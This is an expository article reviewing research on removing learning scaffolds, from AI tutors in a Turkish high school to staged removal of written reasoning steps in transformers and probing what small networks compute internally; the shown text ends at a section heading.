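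In a more recent experiment, *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, four groups practiced a balance task with feedback on none, 33%, 67% or all of their attempts. Only the 67% group improved, both straight after practice and at the retention test, and no group did better on a second balance task. The researchers take this as support for the guidance hypothesis. But the hypothesis doesn't obviously explain why 67% should work when 33% doesn't, and since only one group in four improved, the result could be due to chance.

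### GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

Evidence on answers supplied by AI is more directly relevant because it concerns problems with written solutions. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes, grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered roughly 15% of the semester's math. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked through practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted toward students' grades.

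The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their textbook and notes. Others also had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same GPT-4 model with a longer prompt. Teachers supplied the correct solution and a list of common mistakes for each problem, and the prompt included instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

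An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores. Adding the estimated effect of each tool to the average of the group without AI gives these results, out of 100:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The 17% is relative to a low average and amounts to 5.4 points, though the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost the same as they would have been without it. A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both tools were working.

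The students couldn't tell how the tools had affected their learning either. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

Bastani and colleagues think GPT Base did harm because students copied from it. Students most often asked it some version of "What is the answer?" The researchers asked it that question ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time. Students lost marks in practice on the problems it tended to get wrong. If they had been studying its solutions, its faulty logic should also have misled them on the matching exam problems, but the researchers found no sign of that. Students also lost about as many practice marks to its arithmetic errors as to its errors in logic, although arithmetic errors should have been easier to catch.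 Many students seem to have copied its answers without learning its methods.

This explanation is persuasive, but the comparison between the two tools doesn't prove it, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. It withheld answers and had the correct solutions. The exam also came at the end of the same session, so it didn't measure how much students retained after that day. Its problems were so similar to the practice problems that it tested near transfer at most.

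### Does the result replicate?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in adults recruited online. In the first experiment, participants solved twelve fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already had the solution. The sidebar then disappeared without warning for the last three problems. People who had used it solved 57% of those, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept those in the AI group who had copied answers.

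A second experiment fixed this by using a test before practice to decide whom to exclude. People who had practiced with AI then solved 71% of the problems alone, compared with 77% for those who had practiced without it, a smaller gap but still statistically significant. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had scored similarly before practice, but they chose how to use the tool, so whatever led some people to ask for answers may also have led them to put less effort into the final problems. Those who had asked for answers skipped 13% of these problems, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints.

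Another trial found that AI helped. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of the groups could use ChatGPT or any similar tool. On a test without AI immediately afterward, students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the rest. The researchers roughly estimate that cheating on the test could account for up to a third of that gap. On a second test a week later, which the students hadn't expected, the advantage was still 5.1 points.

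Contractor and Reyes also had a language model sort the students' chat logs by whether the AI had worked with the student or done the work instead. Students who had let the AI do the work scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on the essay they wrote with it, but only 0.02 higher when they wrote alone a week later. Students who had used it mainly to explain things showed the reverse pattern, with almost no advantage on the first essay (0.05) and a larger one on the second (0.22), although the second figure is too uncertain to rule out zero.

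Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 other estimates from 13 randomized experiments and found that AI improved learning by an average of 0.18 standard deviations. The Turkish result, a loss of 0.19, is not typical. Losses often came from studies in which the AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from studies in which it coached the learner. That pattern fits the copying explanation, though the studies also differ in subject, age group and length.

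### What carries over to models

Researchers can easily use both the test without support and the comparison group with models. Bastani and colleagues could tell that GPT Base had done harm only by comparing its users with students who had practiced without it. For a model, the equivalent comparison is with a copy trained on the same questions for the same amount of time, but without the scaffold. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether the scaffold contributed to a good score after its removal.

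The delay matters less for a model. People tire, warm up and forget, so a week's wait removes temporary effects and reveals what lasts. A model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again, so the closest counterpart to a retention test is to train the model on something else and then check whether it still has the old ability.

Transfer tests matter at least as much for models as for people. In the shop example, more refund requests in which photos accompany faults would test near transfer. Requests that include photos of items without faults are more like the problem in which the ball goes back into the box.

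Findings about the order of removal are harder to apply to models, because fading means something different in the two cases. When a worked example leaves out a step, the learner works it out and writes it down instead. When Deng and colleagues removed reasoning tokens from the start of a model's working, the model had to work without those steps being written at all. A finding that backward fading suits people is therefore little reason to remove a model's last steps first.

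The biggest difference is in what makes a learner look for a reason. Copying has a similar effect on both up to a point. Suppose a hint in a training prompt contains the right answer and the model has learned to copy it, giving that answer a probability of 0.99. The network turns a raw score for each possible token into a probability, and the loss $-\ln p$ changes with the right token's score at the rate

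$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial s}=p-1,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the right token and $s$ is its score. With the hint, that is −0.01. If the model had faced the same problem without the hint and given the right answer a probability of 0.3, it would be −0.7, a push 70 times as strong. An answer that the model can copy leaves very little error for training to correct, much as GPT Base left students little reason to solve the problem themselves.

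A student who has copied an answer can still wonder why it's right, and some do. The undergraduates who asked ChatGPT to explain things could have asked it for an essay instead. Gradient descent makes no such choice. It adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss on the training data, and an explanation affects the weights only to the extent that it helps lower that loss. The model's own behavior plays a larger role in reinforcement learning, because the model generates the attempts it learns from, but the reward still determines which attempts training strengthens.

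A new clerk who learned the job from the shop's hundred past refunds might notice that every approved request had a photo, find it odd that a photo would entitle anyone to a refund, and ask the manager. A model in training can't ask anyone, and the rule of approving requests that have a photo already fits all hundred cases.

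## When written steps are taken away, does the ability survive?

Small models can learn to do arithmetic without the written steps they trained with, sometimes as accurately as before. But the early experiments tested them almost entirely on problems like those in training. When researchers later changed the problems, accuracy often fell.

### Addition and multiplication without the working

T5-small, a language model from Google, got no eight-digit sums right when it had to answer directly. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of it on 500 sums with the working written out, and this teacher got 93% of eight-digit sums right. They then trained a student model to give the teacher's final answers without the working. The student got 94.7% right, using an eighth as many tokens as the teacher. A model trained first on the working and then on bare answers, with the same amount of data, got only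 72% right.

The student may have slightly outperformed its teacher because it learned from so many of the teacher's answers. If the teacher's mistakes are mostly random, they have no pattern for the student to learn.

Snell and colleagues also tested whether the skill carried over to word problems, such as how many turkeys two people have altogether. They used a much larger model, which learned direct addition less well (its accuracy on eight-digit sums rose from 1% to 17%). Its accuracy on the word problems rose from 17% to 30%. This is some evidence that the model learned more than a response to one format, although it would also have improved if it had only become more inclined to add the numbers in a problem.

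Multiplication is harder. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) tried to pass on the teacher's internal activity instead of its text. As the teacher wrote out its working, they recorded some of its hidden states, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. They took the first layer's state from the start of the working and the higher layers' states from progressively later steps. One network learned to predict these states from the question alone, and another learned to turn them into an answer. The researchers then trained the two together on answers only, so the combined system could depart from the teacher's reasoning. With this method, GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 OpenAI model, got 96% of five-digit multiplication problems right, compared with 2% when trained only on answers.

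The staged removal that Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024 is simpler, and it worked on longer numbers with a smaller model. These are the results for GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million weights:

| Digits in each number | Trained to write the steps | Trained only on answers | Steps removed in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

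The model can't have memorized the answers, because there are about 810 quadrillion pairs of nine-digit numbers and it trained on 808,000. It also can't have used a separate layer for each written token, because the working for a nine-digit problem is up to 246 tokens long and GPT-2 Small has 12 layers.

The method only partly worked on 11-digit problems. The model still needed some of its steps, though with the others removed it got over 70% right at four times the speed. Two nine-digit runs differed only in their random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training), yet one solved the task and the other failed.

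On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, much less of the ability survived. Mistral 7B, an open model, scored 68% with written steps, 51% after staged removal and 38% when trained only on answers. Phi-3, a Microsoft model, fell from 74% to 31% after staged removal, barely above the 28% it scored when trained only on answers.

Deng and colleagues tested multiplication only on numbers of the same length as those in training, so their results don't show whether the model learned a general method of multiplying or one that works only on nine-digit numbers.

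### A counter that wraps around

Tsilivis and colleagues studied a simpler task, on which they could change the problems without changing the rule. A counter starts at 0, adds each input to its current value, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by $n$:

$$q_{t+1}=(q_t+\sigma_{t+1}) \bmod n,$$

where $q_t$ is the counter's state after $t$ inputs and $\sigma_{t+1}$ is the next input. Inputs and states are whole numbers from 0 to $n-1$.

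Suppose $n=3$ and the inputs are 1, 2, 2, 0, 1. The counter starts at 0, and adding 1 makes 1. Adding 2 makes 3, which wraps around to 0. Adding the next 2 makes 2, adding 0 leaves it at 2, and adding 1 makes 3, which wraps around to 0. The states are 1, 0, 2, 2, 0, and the answer is the last state, 0.

A model that learns with written steps trains on all five states, while a model that learns directly trains only on the last. In staged removal, the model starts with all five and loses one at a time from the left:

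| Stage | What the model writes after reading the inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 2, 2, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 2, 0 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 4 | 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0 |

In stage 1 each state needs one addition. In stage 2 the model has to combine two inputs before it writes anything, and by stage 5 it has to combine all the inputs.

The main experiments used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with four layers and sequences of 15, 20 or 25 inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues ran each combination of task and length with 30 random seeds. Nearly every staged-removal run ended up either very accurate or no better than chance, so they counted the runs that got more than 95% of test sequences right instead of averaging scores. They also tried a task in which the inputs rearrange three objects. The order of the inputs affects the result, so a network can't solve this task by adding them up.

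During training, every input was equally likely. The off-distribution test kept the rule and the sequence length but made large inputs more common. When $n=3$, for example, 2 came up 64% of the time and 0 only 4%. That raises the average total of 25 inputs from 25 to 40, which fewer than one in 1,000 training sequences would reach. The change is mild, because a person who understood the counter would have no more trouble with these sequences than with the training ones.

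### What staged removal kept and lost

Direct training failed. Training with written steps succeeded, and these models did almost as well off-distribution as on familiar sequences.

Staged removal often produced networks that were perfectly accurate on familiar sequences without writing any steps, including on the task with three objects. But it was not reliable, and in one comparison using counters with $n$ equal to 3, 5 and 7, about a third of the runs succeeded. Those runs can't have memorized the sequences, because there are about 847 billion possible sequences of 25 inputs when $n=3$, and each run trained on 6.4 million.

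But these networks were far less likely than the ones with written steps to stay accurate off-distribution. Tsilivis and colleagues followed one run with $n=3$ and another with $n=4$, and in both, off-distribution accuracy fell gradually as they removed more steps.

They suspect the cause is the part of the network that does the arithmetic. A transformer layer has an attention component, which gathers information from different positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which calculates with that information. With written steps, the MLP only adds two numbers smaller than $n$. When $n=3$, there are nine such pairs, and each comes up constantly in training. Without written steps, a shallow network has to combine many inputs at once.

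Suppose that attention collects the total of 25 inputs and the MLP has to find the remainder. Totals near 25 appear in almost every batch, while totals near 40 are very rare. The MLP could learn the right remainder for each common total without learning the pattern that continues to 40. This shortcut would fail in the way that Tsilivis and colleagues observed, but they did not look inside these networks, so it remains a hypothesis.

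### Parallel solutions can be exact

A network can be right on every input without going through the states one by one, by combining neighboring numbers in pairs. In the example above, the starting state and the five inputs are 0, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1. The pairs add up to 1, 4 and 1, and the 4 wraps around to 1. Adding the first two results gives 2, and adding the third gives 3, which wraps around to 0. This takes three rounds of addition instead of five, and the network never works out the state after the second or fourth input.

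The saving in steps grows with the length of the sequence. Each round doubles the number of inputs a result can cover, so 25 inputs and a starting state need only five rounds. This also works when order matters, because two neighboring rearrangements of three objects can be combined into one.

Liu, Ash and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that transformers can represent shallow solutions like this for every semiautomaton, a system with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. These solutions, which they call shortcuts, are exact, and the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

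Tsilivis and colleagues also use "shortcut" for what their networks learned, although many of those networks were not exact. An exact parallel solution would work just as well on sequences with high totals. A network that fails on them may still compute in parallel, but it has learned an approximation that works only on common inputs. The proof by Liu and colleagues shows that good weights exist, but training may not find them.

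### Width, depth and prime numbers

If removing the written steps moved them into the network one layer at a time, deep networks should have an advantage. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this on the counter with $n=7$ and 25 inputs. They compared networks with 4, 10 and 25 layers and about the same total number of weights, so the deeper networks were narrower. At 20 million weights, for example, the MLP width was 4,096 in the four-layer network and 512 in the 25-layer network.

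The extra width helped more than the extra depth, and the 25-layer networks did poorly even though they had a layer for every step. This suggests that the networks found parallel methods instead of running through the old states layer by layer. The evidence is indirect, because deep, narrow networks may be harder to train this way.

Better evidence comes from single-layer networks, some of which also succeeded. One layer can't carry out 25 steps in sequence, since each step needs the result of the one before, so these networks must have been doing something other than the procedure they first learned to write. Deeper networks did better off-distribution for $n=2$, but the weakness remained for $n=3$ and $n=5$.

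Counters were also harder to learn by staged removal when $n$ was 11 or 13 than when it was 14, 15 or 16, and prime values of $n$ were generally the hardest. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that this is because a network can split some counters into smaller ones. To count modulo 15, it can keep one count modulo 3 and another modulo 5. If the inputs add up to 38, the two remainders are 2 and 3. The only number from 0 to 14 with both of those remainders is 8, which is also the remainder of 38 divided by 15. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that each pair of remainders matches exactly one number from 0 to 14.

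They proved that a transformer can use this trick. Write $n$ as a product of powers of different primes, $n=p_1^{v_1}\cdots p_m^{v_m}$. Then some transformer simulates the counter exactly for $T$ steps with

$$O(\log T)\ \text{layers}\quad\text{and MLP width}\quad O\big(p_1^{v_1}+\dots+p_m^{v_m}\big),$$

where $O$ means "growing no faster than, up to a constant factor". For $n=15$ the sum is 3 + 5 = 8, and for $n=14$ it is 2 + 7 = 9. A prime can't be split, so for 13 the sum is 13.

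The researchers conjecture that counters with smaller sums are easier to learn, but the sum can't be the whole explanation. The conjecture fits 14 and 15, but not 16. Because 16 is a power of a single prime, its sum is 16, which is larger than the sum for 11 or 13, but it was easier to learn than either. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the width, so 16 may have a more compact solution that the theorem doesn't cover.

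### A task where exact internalization is provable

Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that staged removal can work perfectly on one task, which is to compute the parity of certain bits in a string of $d$ bits. The parity is 1 if an odd number of the relevant bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The model isn't told which bits are relevant.

Suppose the input is the five bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the relevant positions are the first, third and fourth. All three relevant bits are 1, and three is odd, so the answer is 1. The written steps are the parities of the first relevant bit, the first two and all three, which are 1, 0 and 1.

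This is very hard for a network to learn from answers alone. A guess that includes all but one of the relevant positions is right only half the time, the same as chance, so the learner can't tell that it is close. With just 20 bits and nine relevant positions, there are 167,960 possible sets. The difficulty applies to methods like gradient descent, but if the answers contain no errors, a program can find the relevant positions quickly by solving the examples as simultaneous equations.

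The written steps make the search much easier. The first step always equals the first relevant bit, so it reveals that bit's position. Each later step reveals one more position.

The proof concerns a simplified transformer with one layer. In the position where the network gives its answer, it computes

$$f_W(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j x_j\Big),$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th bit, $w_j$ is the weight that attention gives it, and $\sigma$ is a fixed function that equals 0 on even whole numbers and 1 on odd ones. Training has to find the weights. If $w_j$ is 1 at the relevant positions and 0 elsewhere, the sum is the number of relevant ones, and $\sigma$ turns it into the right answer.

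Let $i_1,\dots,i_k$ be the relevant positions, and let $\oplus$ stand for parity, so that $1\oplus 1=0$ and $1\oplus 0=1$. After the first stage, the network writes all $k$ steps correctly. The researchers then remove the steps from the left, one per stage, and after the last stage the weights $W^{(k)}$ satisfy

$$f_{W^{(k)}}(x)=x_{i_1}\oplus x_{i_2}\oplus\dots\oplus x_{i_k}\quad\text{for every } x\in\{0,1\}^d.$$

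With enough examples in each stage, this happens with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any small $\delta$. The training time is polynomial in $d$ and $\log(1/\delta)$, so it doesn't grow exponentially as the strings get longer. At each stage the network already gives weight to all but one of the bits it needs, so it only has to find the next bit among at most $d$ candidates instead of searching a huge number of sets.

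The network meets the strict definition of internalization because the equation holds for every input, but it has learned an equivalent procedure that doesn't keep the written steps. In the five-bit example, the written procedure goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. The final network can add the three ones and find that 3 is odd, without computing the 0 in the middle.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyzes a version of the task in which the network does keep intermediate results. The relevant bits form a tree, and each level of the tree has its own layer in the network. With eight relevant bits, the first layer computes the parities of four pairs, the second combines them into two, and the third gives the answer. Training removes a whole group of steps at a time, so eight bits need only three stages. What happens to the steps therefore depends partly on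 their form and on the network being trained.

Tsilivis and colleagues' theorem guarantees perfect answers on every input, but their counter networks did very badly off-distribution. They attribute this difference mainly to the function $\sigma$, which they supplied and training never changed. It gives the right answer for a count of 40 even if no training example had a count that high. The counter networks had to learn the equivalent function from examples, while the operation they needed kept changing. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers have not proved it, and they leave a theory of the off-distribution loss to future work.

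### Removing hints one at a time

Staged removal also works when the steps are part of the input. Tsilivis and colleagues used a simple feedforward network, which produces one answer and writes no text. Its input was 25 bits, 12 of them relevant, plus 11 hints: the parity of the first relevant bit, of the first two, and so on up to the first 11. They also made the task harder by mislabeling 10% of the training examples.

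With all the hints, the task is easy, because the last hint leaves only one bit to account for. The researchers then replaced the hints with zeros one at a time, starting with the last, until the network had only the original 25 bits. In the runs they plotted, they used random values instead of zeros so that the network couldn't recognize a missing hint. The network learned to find the parity without hints, while a network that trained for just as long but never had hints failed.

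The hints disappeared from last to first, an order that failed in every run when the researchers tried it with transformers and counters. They think it failed because removing the last written states first moves the combined calculation at each stage, so the transformer has to keep relearning where to do it, whereas removing the first ones first keeps the calculation right after the inputs. Deng and colleagues also got much worse results when they removed steps from the end. The feedforward network doesn't have to relearn this location, because it always gives its answer in the same place.

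The stages were not essential. The network also learned when the researchers mixed examples with different numbers of hints throughout training. Transformers learned the counter this way too, as long as each example included a token indicating how long the answer should be.

A transformer trained on the mixture can answer directly or write out every step, depending on that token. Its off-distribution accuracy improved when it wrote the steps. A model trained by staged removal had lost not only the habit of writing the steps but also the ability to fall back on them when a sequence was unusual.

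### Larger models and longer reasoning

Counters and parities have short, regular steps, while current language models may write thousands of tokens before answering. In *Masked Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati used Qwen3-4B to teach a student with half a billion weights to solve GSM8K problems and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Some students trained on the teacher's full reasoning, and others on its solutions with 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens of the reasoning. They also compared training the student to copy the teacher's text with having it write its own responses and learn from the teacher's probabilities.

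*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) used the same model as teacher and student and tested it off-distribution. The teacher read the problem and an opening portion of its own reasoning, while the student read only the problem. The student wrote a response and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for it. If the teacher had read 70% of the reasoning, the student had to continue as if it had also read that much. If the teacher had read all of it, the student had to go straight to the solution.

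On GSM8K, with all of the reasoning hidden, Qwen3-4B got about 92% right after this training, compared with the teacher's 94%, and used about an eighth as many tokens. That is still nearly 300 tokens, which is plenty to work through a grade-school problem in the solution itself. Before this training, the model already scored 86% with about 260 tokens. So the result doesn't show that it had moved the whole calculation inside the network.

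In *When Internalization Fails*, Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics using reasoning from larger models. When they cut the reasoning short, Qwen wrote more text afterward, which offset much of the reduction in length. Removing the reasoning in stages gave little benefit on these problems, where the reasoning is long and varies greatly between solutions.

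Graph coloring is a stricter test, because the solution is only a list. The model has to assign colors to the points of a network so that no two connected points share one. Kalwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on graphs that need three or four colors and tested it on graphs that need six, made by the same random method or a different one. They also gave it GSM8K, which it had not trained on in this experiment. These are the percentages correct:

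| Training | Familiar graphs | Harder graphs, same method | Harder graphs, different method | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying solutions only | 88.7 | 11.4 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Copying the last 30% of the reasoning and the solution | 94.2 | 52.7 | 72.1 | 68.5 |
| Own responses, all reasoning hidden | 11.5 | 10.5 | 10.6 | 87.0 |
| Own responses, first 70% of reasoning hidden | 97.5 | 79.5 | 88.3 | 87.7 |

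The teacher colored 92% of the familiar graphs correctly, using about 6,000 tokens. The model that copied only solutions did almost as well with about 70 tokens. On the harder graphs its accuracy fell sharply, while the teacher still got 45% and 62% right. On GSM8K, the solution-only model wrote until it ran out of tokens. As in the counter experiments, the ability survived on familiar problems and mostly disappeared on others, this time in a model with 4 billion weights.

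Training the model on its own responses protected its arithmetic but did not teach it to color graphs without reasoning. Its graph-coloring score fell from 29% before training to 11.5% after.

The best results came from hiding part of the reasoning and letting the student write the rest. With the first 70% hidden, the student beat the teacher by a wide margin on the harder graphs. Practice on graph coloring doesn't fully explain this, because a student trained the same way with nothing hidden scored only 46.7% on the harder graphs made by the familiar method. Part of the gain may come from finishing within the token limit. On those graphs, the student with nothing hidden wrote 12,439 tokens on average, and the one with 70% hidden wrote 6,906.

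## What do small models compute after the steps are gone?

Researchers have looked inside several small networks that answer multi-step problems without writing any steps. The successful ones usually contained intermediate results, but not always the same ones as the written steps. On longer problems, they sometimes contained only the last one or two intermediate results.

### How researchers look inside a network

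Suppose a model answers 12 × 34 with no working, and a researcher wants to know whether it finds 12 × 4 = 48 on the way. Each layer produces a hidden state at each position in the text. The researcher can record these states on thousands of similar problems and train a probe to predict the product from them. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes

$$\hat y = w\cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and training sets $w$ and $b$.

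If the probe predicts the product well on new problems, the hidden state contains information about it, but the model may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A powerful probe may also compute the property from other cues, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), which is a reason to prefer simple probes. If a probe fails, the information may be missing, or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

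The logit lens needs no training. A model normally converts its last hidden state into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers. If "48" scored highest halfway through the network, that would suggest the model had reached 48 by then. But *PatchLens* (2026) warns that a model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token. The lens also works badly on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in more than half the layers of two open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read.

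Researchers can also change one part of the input and measure how the scores for the answer change. If replacing the 3 in 34 had no effect on the first digit of the answer, the model couldn't be multiplying properly. This test shows what the output depends on but not what the network computes in between.

Activation patching makes a similar change inside the network. The researcher runs the model on 12 × 34 and on 15 × 34, then repeats one run with a hidden state copied in from the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the direction of copying matters. If copying a state from the 12 × 34 run into the 15 × 34 run changes the answer to 408, that state was sufficient to restore the answer. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the state was necessary, because replacing a necessary state should change the answer. The two tests can give different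 results when two parts of the network carry the same information, since either part may then be sufficient without being necessary.

Patching shows that a state matters, but not what it contains. The state that restores 408 might hold the product 48, or only the digit 2. A patch with no effect is also ambiguous, because networks can have backup components that activate only when something else changes, a problem that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) discusses. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that results can also vary with how researchers alter the input and measure the effect.

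### A small model that multiplies

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared two small transformers, each with two layers and four attention heads per layer, trained from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers. One learned through Deng and colleagues' staged removal, in which the examples lost eight tokens of working with each pass through the 80,800 training problems. The other trained on the same problems with answers alone. The network trained with staged removal solved 100% of 1,000 new problems, while the one trained on answers alone solved under 1%. A 12-layer network trained on answers alone did no better.

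To multiply correctly, a network has to combine many pairs of digits. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two numbers and $c_k$ the digits of the answer. Then

$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+r_{k-1},\qquad c_k=\hat c_k \bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\Big\lfloor\frac{\hat c_k}{10}\Big\rfloor,$$

where $r_k$ is the carry and $r_{-1}=0$. The running quantity $\hat c_k$ is the sum of the products that belong in column $k$, plus the carry from the column to its right. Its last digit goes into the answer, and the rest carries over. For 12 × 34 the calculation goes like this:

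| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Running quantity | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the middle columns are the hard ones. The fourth digit from the right in the answer depends on ten products, four in its own column and six through the carry, and these involve all eight input digits.

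Bai and colleagues swapped one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the successful network, the answer digits responded to the input digits they should depend on, but in the failed network, the middle digits did not respond to some of these inputs.

Linear probes could also read $\hat c_k$ much more accurately from the second layer of the successful network than from the other network. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it can roughly estimate the product of two digits but can't multiply them itself. Both networks had the same kind of probe, so the difference in accuracy must come from the networks.

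The attention patterns suggest that the successful network gathers its products in two stages. In the first layer, each head attends to one pair of digits at a time, one from each number, and the hidden state at that position stores information about the pair. In the second layer, when the network is about to write a digit, the heads attend to the earlier positions that hold the pairs it needs.

For example, computing the third digit from the right, $c_2$, requires $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$ plus a carry. At the position of $b_2$, one first-layer head attended to $a_1$ and $b_1$ and another to $a_0$ and $b_2$. The pair $a_2$ and $b_0$ was available at the position of $b_0$. Two pairs that contribute to the carry, $a_1b_0$ and $a_0b_1$, were available at the position of the first answer digit. Second-layer heads attended to all three positions. With no written steps to look back at, the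 network stored intermediate information at positions in the question and the start of its answer.

A head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted average of a vector for each,

$$\alpha A_i+(1-\alpha)B_j,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the first digit. Adding every vector in one set to every vector in another gives what mathematicians call a Minkowski sum, here a set of 100 points for the 100 possible pairs. Each output therefore tells later components which two digits to multiply. The multiplying itself presumably happens in the MLP, since an average can't do it.

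In the network's last layer, the ten digits also sit at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, occupy matching corners. A digit's position around its pentagon therefore gives its remainder after dividing by 5, and the pentagon it is on gives its remainder after dividing by 2. Together these remainders determine the digit, for the same reason that a counter modulo 15 can split into counters modulo 3 and modulo 5.

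Bai and colleagues fitted this arrangement with six functions of the digit $n$: a constant, $(-1)^n$, and sine and cosine waves that repeat every 10 and every 5 digits. The median fit in the last layer was 0.99, where 1 is perfect and fits to ten random numbers would average about 0.56. The failed network's states showed no obvious pattern.

### Training on the running quantity

The network trained on answers alone got about 81% of individual digits right but almost no complete answers. It first learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the third from the right, but never the four in between. Bai and colleagues conclude that training gets stuck in a solution that ignores some of the digits needed to compute the middle of the answer.

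To test this, they trained a network on answers alone with an additional loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\cdot\frac12\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac18\sum_{k=0}^{7}\big(w_h\cdot u_{h,k}-\hat c_k\big)^2.$$

Here $u_{h,k}$ is the output of second-layer head $h$ just before the network writes digit $k$, $w_h$ is a trained linear readout, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra loss. This extra loss is small when a linear readout can recover the running quantity from two of the heads. The network learned to multiply with 99% accuracy without training on any written steps.

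This is good evidence that the running quantity was what the failed network lacked. But the researchers still helped the new network by supplying an intermediate step as a target for its internal activity instead of as text. The network also learned a slightly different mechanism. It formed similar pairs in the first layer, but one of its second-layer heads attended to all the digits it needed at once.

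The network that learned by staged removal seems to have learned a different but equivalent procedure, which uses the same products of digits as its written steps. Its written working for 12 × 34 would have been the rows 48 and 360 and their total, 408. The running quantities are the column totals 8, 10 and 4, and the 10 appears nowhere in that working. The network may have computed the rows as well, since the researchers probed only for column totals. They also didn't use patching, so the case that the network uses these totals depends on how well the separate findings fit together.

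Despite the paper's title, these results don't show a general limit on transformers. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, cites work in which better training raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9%. Wei argues that multiplication seems to require combining distant digits only because researchers write the numbers in a line. On a grid of digit products, every step involves neighboring cells. A network with 321 weights that repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbors learned the procedure from binary numbers of up to 6 bits and made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

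Wei trained that network on single steps of the procedure, and it carries out every step when it multiplies, so the steps were never removed. Five other types of network, including transformers, failed on longer numbers even with the same grid and training. A step may therefore be much easier to learn when the network's structure fits it.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* builds the match between layers and steps into the model. For a parity task, it assigns each layer to one level of the calculation and prevents that layer from attending to positions at the same level or above. In a test with 16 relevant bits out of 30, attention settled on exactly the two inputs to each step. This shows that a transformer with these restrictions can still carry out the steps internally when it no longer writes them, but not that an ordinary transformer would.

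### Arithmetic with the lines in order

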